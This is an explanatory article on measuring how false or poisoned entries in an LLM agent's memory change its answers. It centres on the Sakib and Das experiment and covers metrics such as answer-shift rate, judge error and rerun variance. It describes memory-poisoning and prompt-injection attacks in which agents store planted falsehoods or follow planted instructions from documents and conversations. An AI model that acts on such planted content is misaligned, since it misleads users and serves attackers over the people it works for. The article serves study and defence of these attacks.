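# Measuring how often false memories change an LLM agent's answers, and why pooled rates hide differences between models

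## LLM agents, their memory and the June 2026 false-memory experiment

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text one small piece at a time. An LLM agent is a larger program that uses an LLM to plan steps, sometimes use tools and stored information, and give an answer or take an action. Many agents now have a memory, a store of facts and records that persists between conversations. If a stored statement is false, the agent may later give a wrong answer even when the question contains no error. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens, most simply with the answer-shift rate, the share of questions whose answer changes once the false statement is in memory.

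The meaning of "agent" settled only recently. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) recall in their survey, *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, that in 2023 and 2024 some researchers used the word for any model that could call a calculator, while others also required planning, memory and reflection. It now usually means a language model combined with planning, memory and tool use. Governments tend to care most about agents' ability to act. In a request for information on agent security, CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described agent systems as capable of autonomous actions that affect the real world. The language model inside an agent is its backend. A developer can replace the backend without changing the rest of the program, and comparisons between models depend on this.

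A model works from a context window, which is the text in front of it at that moment. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that turns a model into an agent. The model may write a function call, such as a database query. The software around the model runs the call and appends the result to the context window, and the model continues from the longer text. Everything the model takes into account has to pass through that window, so a fact in a file has no effect until some part of the program copies it in.

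### What the memory holds and how it reaches the model

A model's parameters are set during training, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. To remember something about a user between conversations, an agent therefore has to store it outside the model. Hu and colleagues classify agent memory by function: factual memory (knowledge about the user and the world), experiential memory (what worked in earlier tasks) and working memory (the scratch space for the current task). A wrong capital city, for example, would belong to factual memory.

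Consumer products work in a similar way. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Claude's memory is a set of short files, one per topic, which the user can open and edit. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company's old name, which the user can correct in one file so that every later conversation gets it right. A single wrong entry can likewise affect every later conversation that draws on it.

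The parts of an agent that decide what to store, what to retrieve and how to show it to the model make up its memory system. Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory*, divide the work into seven stages, and it helps to follow one statement through them. Sakib and Das, whose June 2026 experiment is the central case here, use the example of a memory in which Sydney is the capital of Australia. (It is Canberra.)

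In the first stage, ingestion, the system takes in the conversation or document that contains the statement. Memory construction turns the raw text into a record, sometimes by having a language model extract short facts, and storage puts the record in a database. When someone asks for the capital of Australia weeks later, retrieval searches for records that resemble the question, either by shared words or by comparing numerical representations of meaning, and finds the line about Sydney. Prompt assembly copies that line into the model's input along with the question, and the model produces its answer in the generation stage. The last stage, maintenance, should merge, correct or delete old records, but Omri and colleagues report that many current systems do little or none of this.

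Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write the same process more compactly. Let *U* be the user's input, *M* the stored memories, *R* the retrieval step and *G* the model's generation. The answer *y* is then

*y* = *G*(*U*, *R*(*U*, *M*)).

Adding a false memory *m* changes *M* and leaves *U* exactly as it was. An experimenter can therefore put the same question to the same agent twice:

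clean run: *y* = *G*(*U*, *R*(*U*, *M*))

poisoned run: *y* = *G*(*U*, *R*(*U*, *M* ∪ {*m*}))

If *R* does not select *m*, the model never reads it, and even when *R* does, the model may still answer "Canberra". How often *R* selects a false memory and how often a selected one changes the answer are separate measurements.

Some agents do not search their memory by similarity. Zhang and colleagues note that coding agents load some rule files in full before work starts, while other files enter the context only when the agent opens them. They tested the effect of this difference on nine tasks that each depended on one stored rule, by renaming the rule file so that the same agent no longer loaded it automatically. On three of the tasks, the agent followed the rule in all four runs before the renaming and in none afterwards. To understand a memory's effect, one therefore has to know whether it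 reached the model as well as whether it was stored.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model reads the question, the retrieved records and the output of its tools as one flat sequence of text, and that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from. The line about Sydney therefore reaches the model looking like any other entry in the agent's memory.

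### How a false statement gets there

The most direct way to plant a false memory is to write it into the store by hand. This gives an experimenter exact control over what the memory contains, and some products let users edit their own entries as an ordinary feature. It is less convincing as an attack, because an outsider usually has no such access. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, made this objection to earlier work and showed that false records can also enter through ordinary conversation, when an agent saves its past exchanges and reuses them as examples. They assumed that many users share one memory bank. Where each user has a separate memory, an attacker would first have to pose as the victim, for instance by hijacking the account.

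False statements can also enter an assistant's memory through documents. In the setting that Pulipaka and colleagues study, the assistant reads a web page, email or shared file that someone else controls, and stores a false note about the user as a result. For example, a marketing page might lead the assistant to falsely record that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, which then biases its shopping advice in later conversations. The person who controls the document never accesses the memory store directly and takes no part in those conversations.

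This is possible because agents write to memory on many occasions, often without anyone asking. Dash and colleagues count four: an explicit instruction to save something, a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant, a summary of a conversation that has grown too long or ended, and the conversion of a finished task into a reusable procedure. With an explicit instruction, the agent stores what the instruction contains. In the other cases, the model selects what to store and can save a plausible falsehood as useful information.

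Security writers call deliberately planting false memories "memory poisoning". Microsoft (2026) defines it as an external actor injecting unauthorized instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory. Memories can also become false without an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 product announcement, saved memories tend to go stale and eventually become incorrect. For example, a note that the user is in Singapore becomes false once the trip ends.

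Stale information can also make agents perform worse. Zhang and colleagues gave coding agents documentation for the wrong version of a software library and measured how many tasks they passed. For the library Torch, the pass rate was 75.6% with the right documents, 71.1% with no documents and 37.8% with the wrong ones. For the library Matplotlib, the figures were 65.9%, 58.7% and 52.7%. Agents given the wrong documents therefore did worse than agents given none, by 33.3 percentage points for Torch and 6.0 for Matplotlib.

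### Why a false memory differs from a misleading question

Someone could also type "Sydney is the capital of Australia" directly into the question. The model's input when it answers might then be almost the same as in the memory case, so it is fair to ask whether the distinction matters.

False memories matter for security because they can affect later conversations. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, as saying that memory poisoning "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards". A trick within one conversation usually ends with it, so an attacker has to show the model the misleading text again each time, whereas a false memory only has to be written successfully once. The person who later asks the question may not know that the false statement exists.

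The distinction also matters for measurement. Adding a misleading sentence to the question changes the question. If the answer then changes, the model may just be accepting what looks like the user's own premise, as it should in a hypothetical or a game, so it is hard to say what has gone wrong. With a false memory, the question is identical in the runs with and without it, so any difference between the answers has to come from the memory or from the model's ordinary variation between runs.

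### The experiment of Sakib and Das

Sakib and Das built an agent that answers multiple-choice questions. It has a planner that works out the steps, an external memory store that saves and retrieves information relevant to the task, and a backend that produces the answer. The questions have four options each and cover machine learning, cybersecurity and computer networking. Sakib and Das compared the agent's answers to the same questions before and after they put false information in its memory.

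Multiple choice is a sensible format for measuring whether false memories change an agent's answers. A simple program can check whether the chosen letter has changed, so nobody has to judge whether two differently worded paragraphs mean the same thing. But a quiz covers only a narrow part of what agents do, and it doesn't test actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Sakib and Das tested four backends: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemma2-9B, and Microsoft's Phi3-14B. Anyone can download the last two, which have 9 billion and 14 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 mini dates from 2026 and the other three from 2024. The main strength of the design is that only the backend changed while the agent stayed fixed. If one backend changes its answers more often than another, the cause cannot be a different memory store or a different set of questions. It could still be anything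 the backend does inside the agent, which may include some of the planning as well as the final choice of a letter.

The experiment produced 1,064 evaluated instances, or 266 questions for each backend. The published percentages fit a split of 58 questions in cybersecurity, 110 in machine learning and 98 in networking. Sakib and Das also tried two other manipulations, both meant to push the agent toward option C whatever the question was. One showed it examples that favored C, and the other gave it feedback that favored C after its first answer. Those experiments used a public question bank called Open Quiz Commons, and their percentages fit the same split, so the false-memory questions probably came from there too. The option-C experiments test a habit of picking C rather than a false belief about a fact, and their results are not part of the false-memory figure.

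Sakib and Das leave out some details that another team would need to repeat the work. They do not report the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each piece of text. At a temperature above zero, the model can answer the same question differently on a second try, even if nothing else changes. They also do not report how many times they asked each question in each condition. If they asked only once, some of the changed answers might have changed back on another try.

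They say even less about the false memories. They do not state how many false statements they stored, although they give the comparable numbers for the option-C experiments (five examples in one, at most one retry in the other). The number matters because storing one false statement among many true ones is a very different test from filling the memory with false statements.

The paper also doesn't explain how the false statements were matched to the questions, which is perhaps the most awkward gap. The false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia is a clear example of a false memory, but it has no bearing on a networking question. Two different set-ups could produce the same percentage. If every question had its own false statement, written to contradict the right answer, an unchanged answer would suggest that the backend had resisted the false memory, at least if the agent retrieved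 it. If the statements were more general and many questions had no relevant one, an unchanged answer might mean only that there was nothing in memory to mislead the agent.

Sakib and Das report an attack success rate of 7.80% across all four backends and all three domains, although the rate counts changed answers (83 of the 1,064). It combines results from four quite different language models, and it is an open question how well it describes any of them.

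## Defining and computing the answer-shift rate

The answer-shift rate compares an agent's two answers to each question with one another, and the right answer plays no part in it. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, define it as

answer-shift rate = (1/*N*) Σᵢ I(*y*ᵢ′ ≠ *y*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of questions, *y*ᵢ is the agent's answer to question *i* in the clean run, and *y*ᵢ′ is its answer to the same question in the poisoned run. The indicator I equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they match. The sum is therefore a count of changed answers, and dividing by *N* turns the count into a share.

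The experimenter records the answer letters from both runs and compares them question by question. Five made-up questions are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Question | Right answer | Clean run | Poisoned run | Indicator | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | 0 | none |
| 2 | A | A | D | 1 | right to wrong |
| 3 | C | D | C | 1 | wrong to right |
| 4 | B | A | D | 1 | wrong to another wrong |
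| 5 | D | C | C | 0 | none |

Three of the five letters changed, so the answer-shift rate is 60%. But the agent got two questions right in each run, so its accuracy stayed the same.

Even with multiple choice, a program has to extract the letter from the model's reply, and the extraction rule can greatly change the measured accuracy. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applied two extraction rules to the same saved replies from one model on a set of math problems. Accuracy was 23.2% under one rule and 56.6% under the other. The clean and poisoned runs therefore need the same rule, and the experimenter has to decide beforehand how to count a reply that contains no letter.

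Sakib and Das report 82 changed answers in their text, which would make the rate 7.71%. However, the percentages they print for each backend and domain correspond to a total of 83 changed answers, which makes the rate 7.80%.

### Splitting the shifts

Let *a* be the number of answers that go from right to wrong, *b* the number that go from wrong to right, and *c* the number that go from one wrong option to another. Then

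answer-shift rate = (*a* + *b* + *c*)/*N*

change in accuracy = (*b* − *a*)/*N*

The first formula adds up all the changes. In the second, gains cancel losses, and *c* drops out because moving between two wrong options doesn't change the score. The answer-shift rate is therefore never smaller than the change in accuracy, but it can be much larger.

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 80 right in the clean run. The poisoned run turns out like this:

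| Clean run | Poisoned run | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 68 |
| right | wrong | 12 (*a*) |
| wrong | right | 5 (*b*) |
| wrong | another wrong option | 3 (*c*) |
| wrong | same wrong option | 12 |

The answer-shift rate is (12 + 5 + 3)/100, or 20%. Accuracy changes by (5 − 12)/100, a fall of 7 points from 80% to 73%. The two accuracy scores alone show a net change of only 7 questions, although the agent answered 20 differently.

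Researchers who study model compression, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely, ran into this problem earlier. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that a compressed model could match the original's accuracy while many individual answers flipped between right and wrong. Singh gives an extreme case in which two compressed versions of one model were tested on 1,000 math problems. From one version to the other, 9.12% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right. Correctness therefore changed on 17.66% of the problems, not counting *c*, while accuracy differed by only 0.58 points. Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models still differed on which questions they got right.

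Sakib and Das do not report *a*, *b* and *c* for the false-memory test, or the accuracy of the poisoned run. In their abstract, they say that manipulated memory causes the agent to select incorrect options. This probably happened, but the 7.80% does not measure how often.

The clean-run accuracies do limit how many changes could have been from right to wrong, assuming that the false-memory questions were the Open Quiz Commons ones, as the percentages suggest. An answer can only belong to *b* or *c* if it was wrong in the clean run. Phi3-14B changed 19 of its machine-learning answers but had got only 6 wrong in the clean run, so at least 13 of the 19 must have gone from right to wrong. Applying the same reasoning to every backend and domain gives at least 18 right-to-wrong changes out of the 83. Between 1.7% and 7.8% of all questions therefore went from right to wrong, and accuracy could have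 fallen by as much as 7.8 points or, in theory, risen by as much as 4.4. A rise seems very unlikely, since the false statements were meant to mislead, but one more line in a results table would have settled the question.

The size of *b* also matters because a false statement has no obvious way of teaching an agent the right answer. If many answers go from wrong to right, the agent was probably guessing on those questions and would have changed some of its answers anyway. Measuring this ordinary variation requires a separate control run.

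### Harmful shifts, targeted shifts and questions first answered correctly

The plain answer-shift rate is a good measure of how sensitive an agent is to its memory. A user who relies on the answers will care more about the harmful-shift rate, which counts only changes from right to wrong. In the worked example, this rate is *a*/*N*, or 12%.

One can also compute separate rates for answers that started out right and answers that started out wrong, instead of dividing all changes by *N*. *Are You Sure?* (2023), an experiment in which researchers challenged a model's first answer and recorded whether it changed, defines flip rates this way. In the worked example, the agent changed 12 of its 80 right answers (15%) and 8 of its 20 wrong ones (40%). The overall rate of 20% hides this difference.

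Counting only the questions an agent first answered correctly makes comparisons between strong and weak models fairer. Suppose one agent answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 60, and a false memory then makes each lose one in five of its right answers. The first has 19 harmful shifts and the second has 12. Dividing by all 100 questions gives rates of 19% and 12%, so the weaker agent looks safer only because it had fewer right answers to lose. Sakib and Das found a similar gap in accuracy on the Open Quiz Commons cybersecurity questions, where clean-run accuracies ranged from 60.34% to 98.28%.

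The restricted rate, however, scores the two agents on different sets of questions, and the 60 that the weaker agent got right are probably the easier ones. A better comparison would use only the questions that both agents answered correctly in the clean run.

In a targeted shift, the agent switches to the specific wrong answer that the false memory supports. This comes closest to what an attacker wants. Most work on targeted shifts concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and shows the model the passages it finds. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an early attack on RAG systems, counted an attack as successful when the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer.

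That count can be made without a clean run, but it can then mislead, because some models would have given the chosen wrong answer anyway. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, therefore separate "newly induced" target answers, which appear in the poisoned run but not in the clean one. Suppose the false memories in the worked example led to 11 new target answers (9 on questions answered correctly in the clean run and 2 on questions answered wrongly), while 4 more questions had the target answer in both runs. A plain count of target answers gives 15%, but the targeted-shift rate is 11%.

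Targeted shifts also help identify the cause. A four-option question has three wrong answers, so an agent that was merely confused by the extra text would choose the target in about a third of its harmful shifts, or 4 of the 12. If it chooses the target in 9 of them, it most likely relied on the false statement.

| Measure | In the worked example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-shift rate | 20 of 100 (20%) | how often the answer changes at all |
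| Harmful-shift rate | 12 of 100 (12%) | how often the agent loses a right answer |
| Harmful shifts among questions first answered correctly | 12 of 80 (15%) | how well the agent holds on to what it got right |
| Targeted-shift rate | 11 of 100 (11%) | how often the agent newly adopts the false answer |
| Change in accuracy | −7 points | how much worse the agent does overall |

### Steering gain

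Sakib and Das used a different measure for their two attempts to push the agent toward option C. They call it steering gain and define it as

SG = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (I(*y*ᵢ′ = C) − I(*y*ᵢ = C))

where *y*ᵢ′ is now the answer after the steering attempt. A question contributes +1 if the agent moved to C, −1 if it moved away from C, and 0 otherwise. Steering gain is thus the share of C answers afterwards minus the share before. Sakib and Das describe it as a relative increase, but the formula gives a difference in percentage points. A rise from 10% to 20% is a gain of 10 points, although the agent now picks C twice as often.

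Steering gain is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions cancel. If 8 answers out of 100 move to C and 8 others move away from it, steering gain is zero even though at least 16% of the answers changed. Changes among A, B and D do not affect it. Three of the twelve steering gains that Sakib and Das report for the attack with examples are exactly zero, and the table does not show whether the agent ignored the examples in those cases or its answers moved equally in both directions.

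Dahal and Xiong found such a cancellation in real data. They took 100 questions, planted one false passage for each in a RAG system's documents, and counted the answers that contained the attacker's chosen text. The count was 60 both without a defense and with TrustRAG, a defense that filters the retrieved passages and tries to resolve conflicts between them. TrustRAG had removed the attacker's text from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others.

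### Free-text answers need a judge

Those 60 answers also show what becomes harder when the agent writes sentences instead of picking a letter. Dahal and Xiong had counted an answer as a success for the attacker if the target text appeared anywhere in it. They then read all 40 of the answers that had changed status. Of the 20 removals, 16 were genuine. Of the 20 new target answers, only 6 were, because in the other 14 the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. When they had a language model judge whether each answer actually endorsed the target, the count fell from 35 without the defense to 11 with it. A defense that seemed useless under one scoring rule was the best they tested under the other. (The judge was uncertain about 9 of the answers without the defense and 10 with it, and these do not count as endorsements.)

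String matching, the search for a fixed piece of text in an answer, can also fail in simpler ways. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the example of a target answer "no", which a program will find inside "I do not know". *PURPOSE* (2026) describes the reverse error. The right answer was "midpiece" and the longer false answer contained that word, so a rule that looked for the right answer recorded a failed attack even though the model had given the false answer.

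*PoisonedRAG* checked string matching against human readers in 2024 and found similar success rates. Both results can be true, because string matching works well enough when a model gives one short answer, but less well when a system weighs conflicting sources and discusses them, as the systems in *PURPOSE* do.

Some disagreements come from the definition of success rather than from errors. One answer in *PURPOSE* listed both 1850 and 1851 as correct, although one was the planted falsehood. *PURPOSE* counts that toward the attacker's success. *Architecture Matters* (2026), a comparison of RAG systems, requires that the response contain the target answer and not give the correct one, so the same reply would not count. Both rules are reasonable, but they will give different rates.

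Computing the answer-shift rate also requires a judge when the answers are free text. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are the same answer but different strings, so comparing the strings directly would wrongly count a shift.

How much can the choice of judge matter? Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested this on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. They applied eight automated evaluators to identical responses from two models. The measured attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, against 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models according to a human annotator. One evaluator put the first model at 4.4% and the second at 1.9%, while another put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, which reverses the order. (The first of these gaps was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.)

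Even with a single judge, the ASR depends on the cutoff. When Wan and colleagues used one judge's scores on a scale of 1 to 5, the ASR was 4.6% if they counted scores of 3 or higher as successes and 1.3% if they counted only 5s. Many researchers leave such choices unexplained. Of the 76 papers on attack testing that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm.

### Two success rates for one attack

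Two success rates can differ widely even when the replies are judged in the same way. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both 76.6% and 35.6% for the same attack on an agent's memory. In both cases, a reply counted as a success if it contained one fixed sentence that the attacker had chosen in advance, but the two rates cover different sets of questions.

Tian and colleagues planted a single record about a topic such as health and later asked the agent questions on that topic. The memory system retrieved the record for 46.5% of the questions, and the model produced the attacker's sentence on 76.6% of those. Both happened on 35.6% of all the questions, which is the product of the two rates. On a second memory system, the rates were 37.2% for retrieval, 48.6% for success after retrieval and 18.1% overall.

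The higher figure describes the model's behavior once it has retrieved the planted record. The lower one is closer to what users would experience when they ask about the topic. Sakib and Das's 7.80% resembles the lower figure because it includes every question, whether or not the agent retrieved anything false, but it differs in counting any change of answer letter as a shift.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

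Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, offer a general way to think about such differences. They treat an ASR as an estimate, much as an opinion poll is an estimate of how a whole country would vote. The quantity behind it, which they write as α, is the probability that an attack succeeds, and three choices fix what α means:

- The threat model sets out what the attacker is trying to achieve, how often each goal comes up and what the attacker is able to do.
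- The success criterion determines which responses count as successes.
- The aggregation rule determines how several attempts at one goal combine into a single success or failure.

If two studies differ in any of these, their ASRs may estimate different things. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More patients would make both numbers more precise but would not make them comparable. They conclude that comparing ASRs is meaningful if it makes sense to compare the two α's and each ASR measures its own α accurately.

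By this standard, Sakib and Das's comparison of four backends is fairly reliable, since only the backend changed. The gap between their 7.80% and the 35.6% in *InjecMEM* doesn't show that one attack is four or five times as effective, because Sakib and Das count any changed letter after a false fact, while *InjecMEM* counts one exact sentence after a planted command.

#### One attempt against the best of many

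The aggregation rule is easy to overlook and can change a result enormously. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with ASRs of 31% and 89%. The first method had one response per request, while the second had 392, 8 at each of 49 model settings, of which the researchers scored only the most promising. With 392 attempts, a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The comparison therefore cannot show that the second method is better.

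They also tested one model without a jailbreak method. They sent it 160 plain requests 50 times each, at a high temperature, and counted a request as successful if any of its 50 replies was. The attack success rate (ASR) was 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although the two studies used different judges.

The best-of-*K* rate depends on both the average single-attempt success rate and how that rate varies across questions. Take two sets of questions with an average of 20%. In the first, every question has a 20% chance of success, and after ten attempts 89% of the questions have succeeded at least once. In the second, half the questions have a 40% chance and the rest have none, and after ten attempts about 50% have succeeded at least once. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature, the single-attempt rate stayed at about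 20% across most settings, but more requests had some chance of success and the best-of-49 rate climbed.

The same choice arises for false memories when an agent carries out many tasks after one is planted. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one malicious instruction per run and let the agent continue through a series of later sessions. With a memory system called Memora, already filled with a long history of harmless conversations, the agent followed the instruction at least once in 45.16% of runs and in 5.32% of all later sessions.

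The share of runs and the share of sessions can rank memory systems differently. In a simpler test without the long history, the agent followed the instruction at least once in 24.73% of runs with Graphiti and 16.67% with Letta. By share of sessions, Letta did worse, at 15.30% against Graphiti's 7.76%, because the attack worked in fewer runs but kept recurring in those where it worked. The share of runs is more useful when a single unauthorized payment is the main concern, while the share of sessions is more useful for estimating how much of an agent's work is affected.

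#### How errors by the judge distort the rate

Now suppose that two studies agree on all three choices. Their ASRs can still differ because of the judge. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that for single attempts the expected ASR is then

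TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In one example, attackers defeat each of two systems half the time, so α is 50% for both. The judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses, yet the measured attack success rate averages 46% for the first system and 60% for the second.

This happens because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. The example's figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first, which gives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For the second they imply 90% and 30%, which gives 0.60. Most of the judge's errors on the first system are successes marked as failures, while most on the second are failures marked as successes. The comparison can therefore be wrong even though the judge is 80% accurate on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model under test.

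With both error rates in hand, one can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both systems. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) proposes a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. This removes false positives but, as the paper notes, doesn't account for missed successes. In the example, it would give 38% and 45%.

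False positives distort the ASR most when attacks rarely succeed. A judge might recognize 96% of real successes and wrongly accept 20% of failures. If an attack truly succeeds 75% of the time, the two kinds of error nearly cancel and the expected ASR is 77%. If it truly succeeds 8% of the time, the expected ASR is about 26%, and most of the counted successes are false positives. Wan and colleagues had an evaluator whose reported successes were mostly false positives. Their human annotator found 48 successes among 1,040 responses. The evaluator counted 58, but the annotator had marked 45 of those as failures.

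Repeated attempts make this worse because each one gives the judge another chance to err. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and any flag in 50 attempts counts as a success, a system that gives only harmless replies will show an ASR of about 64%, provided the errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that the attack with the highest ASR, which relied on many samples, had the lowest ASR after correction for the judge's precision.

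When the rate is as low as the 7.80% Sakib and Das report, comparing answer letters is considerably better than judging free text, because a judge's false positives alone could produce a rate that high.

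## How often answers change without any false memory

An agent can answer the same question differently when asked again, even if nobody has changed its memory. To measure how often this happens, an experimenter repeats the clean run and calculates the share of answers that differ, called the rerun shift rate. The excess shift is the answer-shift rate minus the rate in a control run such as this one. If 20% of answers change after a false memory is added and 6% change on a plain repeat, the excess shift is 14 percentage points.

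### Why the same question gets different answers

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, then

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The program then usually samples the next token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Many programs sample by default. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) lists the default settings of five frameworks for running models, and the default temperatures range from 0.6 to 1.0.

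Rounding can change a model's answer even at a temperature of zero, when the program always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders. The two sums differ in their last binary digit in a common 16-bit format but are identical in a 32-bit format.

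Repeating the same calculation gives the same rounding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got exactly the same result each time. The rounding can change when the server groups its work differently. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a server may process one user's request in a batch with other people's, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up long sums. Someone who sends the same question twice can therefore get two different answers because the server was busier the second time.

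These tiny differences are usually harmless, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead and the two answers diverged.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities directly, with 50 runs per setting. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and much larger between about 0.1 and 0.9. This follows from the softmax function. With two options, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes the probability by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ, so a change of 0.1 moves a probability of 50% to 52.5% but one of 99% only to 99.1%. The variation grew with batch size but was similar across four types of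 processor and across models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Since the underlying noise is much the same for all the models, Fu and colleagues conclude that some give less stable answers mainly because they more often choose between options with similar probabilities or write longer responses.

The software that runs the model is a third source of variation. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models through five serving programs and compared the answers with those from a reference program, using greedy decoding throughout. In one comparison, 27.37% of a model's answers to 1,319 math problems differed from the reference. Much of this difference came from hidden defaults, such as a penalty on repeated words in Ollama, one of the programs. Turning the penalty off raised that model's accuracy by 11.67 points. Repeating a test within one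 program usually left the score unchanged. Serving software therefore matters mainly when the clean and poisoned runs, or two backends under comparison, use different programs or settings.

### The expected disagreement between two runs

Suppose that an agent chooses the four options of a question with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₄. Two independent runs both give option *k* with probability *p*ₖ², so they agree with probability Σ*p*ₖ². The expected rerun shift for that question is therefore

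1 − Σ*p*ₖ²

and the average over all questions is the expected rerun shift rate.

| Probabilities of the options | Expected rerun shift |
|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 9.5% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 32% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 each | 75% |

If an agent chooses the same option in 80% of its runs, the choices in any two runs will differ almost a third of the time.

Let *q*ₖ be the probabilities in the poisoned run. A clean and a poisoned run disagree with probability 1 − Σ*p*ₖ*q*ₖ. If the false memory changes the probabilities of two answers from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, the disagreement rate is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 50%. Two clean runs disagree 32% of the time, so the excess shift is 18 percentage points.

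The false memory in this example actually lowered the probability of the first option by 30 points, so the excess shift understates its effect. With two options, where *p* and *q* are the clean and poisoned probabilities of the first, the excess shift equals

(*p* − *q*)(2*p* − 1)

which here is 0.3 × 0.6. If the agent was split evenly to begin with, the second factor is zero. A false memory could then make it choose the wrong option every time without raising the disagreement above 50%. The excess shift can even be negative. If the memory pushes the agent from 0.8 and 0.2 to complete certainty about its usual answer, clean and poisoned runs disagree only 20% of the time, 12 points less than two clean runs. An excess shift near zero is therefore weak evidence that a memory had no effect, at least on questions where the agent was unsure.

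Accuracy can hide answers that change on a rerun, just as it hides changes caused by a false memory. An agent that always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right may never change an answer. An agent with an 80% chance of getting each question right would also score about 80%, but on average at least 32% of its answers would change on a rerun.

### Ten repeats of the same questions

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured this kind of instability in multiple-choice answers. They used MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, and asked each model every question ten times. They counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same letter at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, the lowest of the three they tested, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered between 53% and 79% of the questions consistently,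 while three larger models answered 96% to 99% consistently.

These figures imply a minimum rerun shift rate. If a model fails the test on a question, its most common answer appears in at most eight of the ten runs, so at least 16 of the 45 possible pairs of runs (36%) disagree. Multiplying this percentage by the share of inconsistent questions gives the minimum rate.

| Model | Consistent at 0.3 | Lowest rerun shift rate at 0.3 | Consistent at 1.0 | Lowest rerun shift rate at 1.0 |
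|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 16.7% | 11% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 7.5% | 50% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 74% | 9.2% | 34% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 0.7% | 94% | 2.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 0.4% | 98% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 1.4% | 87% | 4.6% |

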